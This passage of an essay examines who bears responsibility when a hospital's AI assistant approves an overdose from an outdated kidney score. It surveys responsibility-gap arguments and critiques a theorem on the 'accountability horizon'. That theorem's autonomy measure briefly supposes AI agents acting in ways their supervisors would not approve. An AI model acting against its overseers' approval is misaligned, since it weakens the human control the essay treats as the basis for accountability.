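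| Assistant's provider | 1, for the assistant's missing warning | Keep logs and announce changes: done | Models often overlook dates | Little, unless it sold the assistant for dosing |
| Hospital | 1, for the assistant's missing warning | Set a maximum age and approve the assistant: no age set | One test with an old score would have shown the problem | Most |
| Pharmacist | 1, for the missing check | Confirm the score and date in the laboratory record: not done | Kidney scores change | Depends on the time available |

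Four parties are equally responsible but deserve different amounts of blame. The hospital deserves the most because it neglected a written duty that it could easily have fulfilled. Investigators can settle much of the pharmacist's case from the log. If prescriptions were arriving every ten seconds, the hospital had assigned a duty that nobody could carry out. If the queue was empty and the pharmacist still didn't open the record, the pharmacist deserves a larger part of the blame. These judgments don't determine who pays compensation, because the rules can require a party to pay even if it isn't to blame.

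### Repairs

Everyone whose step scored 1 has something to repair, including those who deserve little blame. A useful repair order identifies the exact fault. In a constructed example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent's instructions used a payment limit of $50,000 when the official policy set it at $25,000, so an invoice for $45,000 went to the wrong department. The fault record names the file and section, the wrong text, the right text and the policy that settles the matter. For the hospital, the orders would be:

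- The chief pharmacist sets a maximum age of 1.5 days for this drug and records the reason.
- The builder makes the tool return an error when a score is older than the limit or has no sample date.
- The hospital's software shows the score, its age and the limit beside every answer about a dose.
- The pharmacy manager changes the staffing or the number of approvals so that each one leaves time for a check.

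Retraining the pharmacist would be the easiest order to issue, and it would leave the tool returning old scores to everyone else.

Chockler and Halpern's responsibility score can also show how much the repairs achieve. They suggest applying it to the outcome people want, to measure how well a system tolerates faults. Before the repairs, only the pharmacist's check could stop an old score, so a safe dose depended entirely on the check, which had a responsibility score of 1. If the tool's error message and the software's display can each stop an old score as well, the check's responsibility score falls to 1/3, because both of the other safeguards would have to fail before a safe dose depended on the check. This holds only if the safeguards can fail separately. All three use the sample date, so a wrong date in the laboratory record could defeat them together.

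The builder's announcement that the tool is fixed is only a claim, like those that Lei and Lei checked. Their test looked only at whether the code was present, not whether it worked. Somebody at the hospital should therefore replay the overdose with the repaired tool and confirm that the answer changes. They should also replay a case with a score from that morning, to make sure the tool hasn't started rejecting good results. The hospital should then add both cases to the questions it reruns after every change.

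The hospital should also search the log for every other dose approved using a score older than the new limit. Some of the patients may still be taking too much.

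## Whether responsibility can be left with no one

In the overdose case, the hospital deserved most of the blame. Some philosophers argue that AI will also create responsibility gaps, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm, however thorough the investigation.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the usual view that blame requires both control and knowledge. Someone who operates an ordinary machine has both, because the manual describes what the machine will do. By using it as described, the operator accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

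Matthias argues that machines that learn during use break this arrangement. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that records how hard each kind of ground was to cross, uses those records to steer and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. He thinks society won't give these machines up, so morality and law will have to deal with this gap in responsibility in some other way.

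He considers two objections. The first is that a human expert could check every result, but he replies that people build such machines for places without experts, such as a rural clinic that needs lung cancer diagnoses. The second is that the manufacturer may know how often the machine fails. He replies that a failure rate doesn't rule out any particular error, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible.

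### Testing the argument on retrieval

Matthias's paper helps explain how retrieval differs from his examples. He contrasts neural networks, whose stored knowledge nobody can read directly, with older systems that hold explicit facts people can inspect and correct. A hospital's AI assistant has a part of each kind. Nobody can tell from the model's internal numbers why it wrote "the full dose is fine", but a pharmacist with access can open the laboratory record and see a score of 34 and its date. An expert is also present, and the model normally doesn't learn from one conversation to the next, so the hospital's tests stay informative until somebody changes the system.

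Anyone could have predicted this kind of error, even though nobody could have predicted that the assistant would overlook the date for this patient on this morning. One test with an old score would have revealed the problem. The hospital can use an error rate to decide whether to use the assistant at all, though Matthias is right that the pharmacist can't use it to identify which answer is wrong. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* summarises a similar argument by Johannes Himmelreich, that a commander who can't control what an autonomous weapon does still controls the risk of harm.

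Some errors would get past every reasonable precaution. Suppose two blood samples were swapped, and the assistant correctly reported a recent but wrong score. The patient could be harmed without anyone deserving blame. Such an accident can also happen without AI. Matthias gives a similar example, in which a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle while steering it through a sandstorm with a long radio delay. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost.

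### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one kind of gap. The table applies their four kinds to the hospital.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved in an overdose has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to another person | The pharmacist can tell the patient only that the assistant approved the dose |
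| Public accountability | A public body's explanation to people entitled to question it | A public hospital can't explain its dosing because a supplier keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The builder's engineers think that dosing is not their concern |

Retrieval helps most with moral accountability. A pharmacist can give the patient a proper reason by showing the score, its date and the dose rule, without explaining how the model works. Retrieval does little for active responsibility, because a link to a record doesn't make engineers care about doses.

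Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against expecting one remedy to close all four gaps. A law could make the supplier compensate the patient, for example, but the pharmacist might still have no explanation to give.

### Many hands

They add that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning. A good log solves much of the problem of many hands because it lets outsiders see who did what. But a harder version of the problem remains even with a perfect log.

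Suppose pharmacists complain that the assistant's answers are too long, and over two years several people shorten them. One removes the sample date because the answer still gives the score's age. Another removes the age because the answer links to the record, and a third removes the score because it is in the record too. Each change looks harmless, but together they reduce the answer to "the full dose is fine" and a link that few people open.

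As in the overdose case, a single step can have a full degree of responsibility, so the blame should not be split into small, equal parts. Here that step was the change that removed the last working safeguard. If each person made a reasonable choice given what they knew, the fault is that no one reviewed the answer as a whole. The hospital is responsible for that, and so is the medical director if approving changes was part of the job.

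The problem is worse when no organisation is in charge of the whole system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car that depends on a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers and several public agencies. A hospital is in a better position, because it chose which laboratory, tool and assistant to combine.

### Whether missing blame is a problem

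In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon explain that he regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices, which includes asking for reasons as well as blaming. On this view, who is responsible depends on how people hold one another responsible. Matthias and his followers instead think that a person must have control and knowledge before anyone may hold them responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who combined Tigard's view of responsibility with belief in a gap.

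Oimann and Tollon use the example of children to show an obvious difficulty with Tigard's view. Small children would not become responsible for their mistakes if most people began to blame them. Defenders usually reply that blame must also be fitting. But then a pharmacist who had no way to know a score was wrong would have a good defence, the familiar one of not knowing. Tigard argues more convincingly that people can demand reasons even when blame is out of place.

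Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that they need not be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Much of this dispute is about what "gap" means, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be split in two. Königs is right if a gap is any harm for which nobody is to blame, since that includes ordinary accidents. But if a gap is a harm for which somebody ought to be to blame and nobody is, then it is a problem by definition.

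Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's comparison of AI with bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this if the risk was as low as technology allowed and no individual bore too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. Their objection is fair for a weapon or a car that learns, but weaker for retrieval, where a hospital can set a maximum age for a retrieved score and test whether the software enforces it.

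*The risks of autonomous machines* also shifts attention from blame to risk. It argues that some harms are blameless, that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the others, and that the real concern is a machine that is riskier than it should be. This seems the best account of the hospital's assistant, if the hospital is added to those who may be indirectly to blame.

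Still, a finding that nobody is to blame has drawbacks. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, that victims may go without compensation, and that the public may look for a scapegoat. In a hospital, the scapegoat would probably be the pharmacist.

### Taking responsibility without blame

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that some harms may be nobody's fault but argues that the people who made the system must still take responsibility for them. Goetze compares these people to a parent whose child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parent did nothing wrong, but we expect them to apologise, check on the cousin and help clean up. A parent who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would have misunderstood what being a parent involves.

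Goetze explains this as "moral entanglement". The parent's choices have shaped the child's behaviour so much that it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the other's begins. Developers are entangled with their software in a similar way, because they chose the training data, set its goals and decided when it was ready. When the software harms people, its developers owe them an apology, an explanation and compensation where possible, and should change the system.

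Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. He argues that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did everything right. His example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who kills a child who runs into the road. The parents may ask the driver what happened, and it would be disrespectful for the driver to call it bad luck and leave. Kiener expects many people to be answerable for harm involving AI, because many contribute to a system and have duties to make it safe. The difficulty is then practical, since a patient with ten people to ask may get only a partial answer from each.

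Both accounts fit the hospital well. It put the assistant into use and had a duty to guard against overdoses, so it owes the patient an explanation even if nobody was careless. But apologizing without accepting blame can be a way to avoid deserved blame, so the hospital should first find out whether anybody neglected a duty.

### Whether the AI system could answer for itself

Companies are not human, yet people hold them responsible. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether machines could be held responsible too. There are other arguments for holding machines responsible. Goetze discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that a system trained by reward and penalty responds to something like praise and blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga, whose theorem is explained below, cite evidence that ordinary people already attribute moral agency to AI while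 denying that it is conscious.

Goetze objects that retraining a model is more like retraining a dangerous dog than blaming a person, because it doesn't treat the model as a member of the moral community. According to Oimann and Tollon, Robert Sparrow has a stricter standard, under which a responsible machine would need inner states about as complex as a person's and would have to express them in a way that makes moral demands on us.

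Goetze's paper also relied on the claim that machines have no moral understanding, which was easier to defend in 2022. Current models can discuss the ethics of an overdose in detail. But being answerable also means bearing consequences. If a hospital switches off its assistant, the hospital loses a service and the supplier loses a customer, while it is hard to identify anything the assistant loses. A company, by contrast, can pay money, and a court can question its directors.

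A law could attach a fund to an AI system from which patients could claim compensation, but people would have supplied the money, and somebody would still have to explain the error and fix the tool. Naming the system as the answerable party would also give everyone else an excuse, which California's law already limits in court. The argument against holding AI answerable applies to present systems, and it would weaken if a future system had lasting interests of its own that a penalty could affect.

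### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that a responsibility gap is sometimes unavoidable. Their theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another, and it sets four conditions, or axioms, for dividing responsibility fairly. Let s be a party's share of the responsibility for a type of outcome, and let f be the party's foresight, meaning the probability of that outcome given what the party did and knew.

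1. **Attributability:** only a party whose action affected the outcome can have a share, so s > 0 requires some causal effect.
2. **Foreseeability bound:** no share can exceed the party's foresight, so s ≤ f.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share reaches a fixed minimum above zero.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The AI agents may have shares too. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each agent's autonomy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

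A = x × e

Here x is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor would not approve, and e is the proportion of the agent's beliefs that the supervisor can't infer. If several agents are involved, A is the lowest of their scores.

The theorem also needs a loop containing at least one person and one AI agent, in which each member's output affects the next and eventually comes back. A pharmacist who asks once and approves the answer is not in a loop. A pharmacist whose reaction changes the assistant's next answer arguably is. With n as the number of members in the smallest such loop, the proof runs as follows:

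1. Take an outcome that only the members of this loop affect. By attributability, everyone outside it has a share of zero.
2. An observer can predict the part of the agent's behaviour that follows the supervisor, which is 1 − x. Of the rest, the observer can predict only the fraction 1 − e. The total is (1 − x) + x(1 − e), which simplifies to 1 − xe, or 1 − A.
3. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every member's forecast of the outcome depends on predicting such an agent, so no member's foresight exceeds 1 − A. By the foreseeability bound, no share does either.
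4. The n shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − A).
5. Completeness requires them to add up to 1, so n(1 − A) must be at least 1. This means that A can be at most 1 − 1/n.

If A is above 1 − 1/n, a threshold called the "accountability horizon", no division of responsibility satisfies the axioms. The threshold is 0.5 for one person and one agent, about 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity, though a high enough minimum share can lower the threshold.

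Suppose a pharmacist and an assistant form a loop, and the assistant has x = 0.9 and e = 0.8. Then A is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and each share of responsibility is at most 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The two shares add up to at most 0.56, so at least 44% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. If x = 0.4 and e = 0.5, A is only 0.2 and the shares could add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's clinical example, a loop of one doctor and two AI agents, has an autonomy of 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.67. An invented trading system scores 0.621. When they raise its autonomy to 0.7, 10% of the responsibility has no owner. All 3,000 systems they simulated behaved as the formula predicted. They acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

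They conclude that transparency and audits can't remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. This conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because by their definition a tool that helps the supervisor understand the agent's beliefs lowers e, and therefore the agent's autonomy. An assistant that shows the score, its date and the dose rule could bring a system back below the horizon this way.

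### Problems with the premises

The step that limits foresight is weak when the loop contains one person and one agent. The agent then has only the person to predict, and the model gives people no autonomy score. The proof therefore doesn't show that the agent's own share is limited, and the threshold of 0.5 depends on that limit.

The other weakness matters more for retrieval. People can sometimes predict a type of outcome even when they can't predict what an agent will do next. A hospital whose tool returns old scores can be almost certain that an overdose will eventually happen, even if it can't predict any particular answer. Foresight of a type of error can therefore be high even when autonomy is high. The paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary frequency in its formula for a single pair of parties, but the limit of 1 − A leaves it out.

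Rare harms cause the opposite problem. Suppose the kidney score was 1.5 days old, everyone knew there was a 5% chance that it had fallen below the limit, and it had. The pharmacist, hospital, builder, provider and assistant can each have at most 5% of the responsibility, or 25% in all, so 75% is left with no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that systems without loops, like this one, can always satisfy the axioms, but their argument assumes that the foresight of everyone who contributed adds up to at least 1. Here it adds up to 0.25.

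The problem is using the probability of a harm to limit someone's share of responsibility for it. A driver who runs a red light may have only a 1% chance of hitting someone, but if they do, nobody would limit their responsibility to 1%. Their responsibility depends on whether they should have guarded against the risk. Tibebu and Shemtaga partly base the limit on the legal idea of proportional causation, which scales liability to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability is about what caused a past harm, not how foreseeable the harm was.

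Completeness is doubtful too, because shares of responsibility may not add up to 1. In an accident the blame may add up to zero, and in the overdose case the degrees of responsibility added up to 3. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that unassigned responsibility is a failure of governance. They add that if people accept a total of only g, the threshold merely rises to 1 − g/n, which is 0.75 for one person and one agent when g is 0.5. But they still treat responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide, which is the point in dispute.

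### Joint liability and duties accepted in advance

Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole of a harm that can't be divided. The patient could claim full compensation from either the hospital or the builder. Each then has a share of 1, so no part of the responsibility is left with no one. The theorem doesn't apply here because the shares no longer add up to 1.

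Tibebu and Shemtaga don't treat this as a refutation. They cite joint liability as evidence that the law rejects partial allocation, and as a precedent for the shared arrangements they think highly autonomous systems will need. Their theorem covers only frameworks that divide responsibility among individuals, and they leave a method for groups to a later paper. They claim that limiting a group's responsibility to what its members can foresee together would only raise the threshold. For retrieval, though, pooling knowledge could help a great deal. The builder knows the tool returns old scores and the hospital knows it uses them to set doses, so together they can foresee the overdose.

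Under joint liability, a hospital that has compensated the patient may want to recover some of the money from the builder. The two can agree in their contract beforehand how to divide the cost, and they don't have to base the division on what each could have foreseen.

A person or institution that accepts a duty in advance can be responsible for an error without having foreseen it. When the medical director signs the list of accepted risks, the director agrees to explain any overdose the assistant contributes to, and the hospital agrees to pay. This is close to Kiener's account, in which having the duty and causing the harm are enough to make someone answerable.

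Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that an organisation can have only two of three things: highly autonomous AI, shares of responsibility that match what each party caused and foresaw, and responsibility that is fully assigned. If a named overseer is held responsible, the shares no longer match cause and foresight, especially if the overseer had no effect on the outcome. This is a good objection to holding a figurehead responsible. It is weaker for a director who approved the assistant and could have switched it off, because the director did affect the outcome. The director may still not have foreseen the outcome, but limiting responsibility to what someone foresaw makes sense for blame, not for a duty to explain or pay.

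The acceptance should therefore state what the director has agreed to. If the hospital later treats the signature as consent to take the blame for an error nobody could have foreseen, it has only moved the moral crumple zone from the pharmacist to the director.
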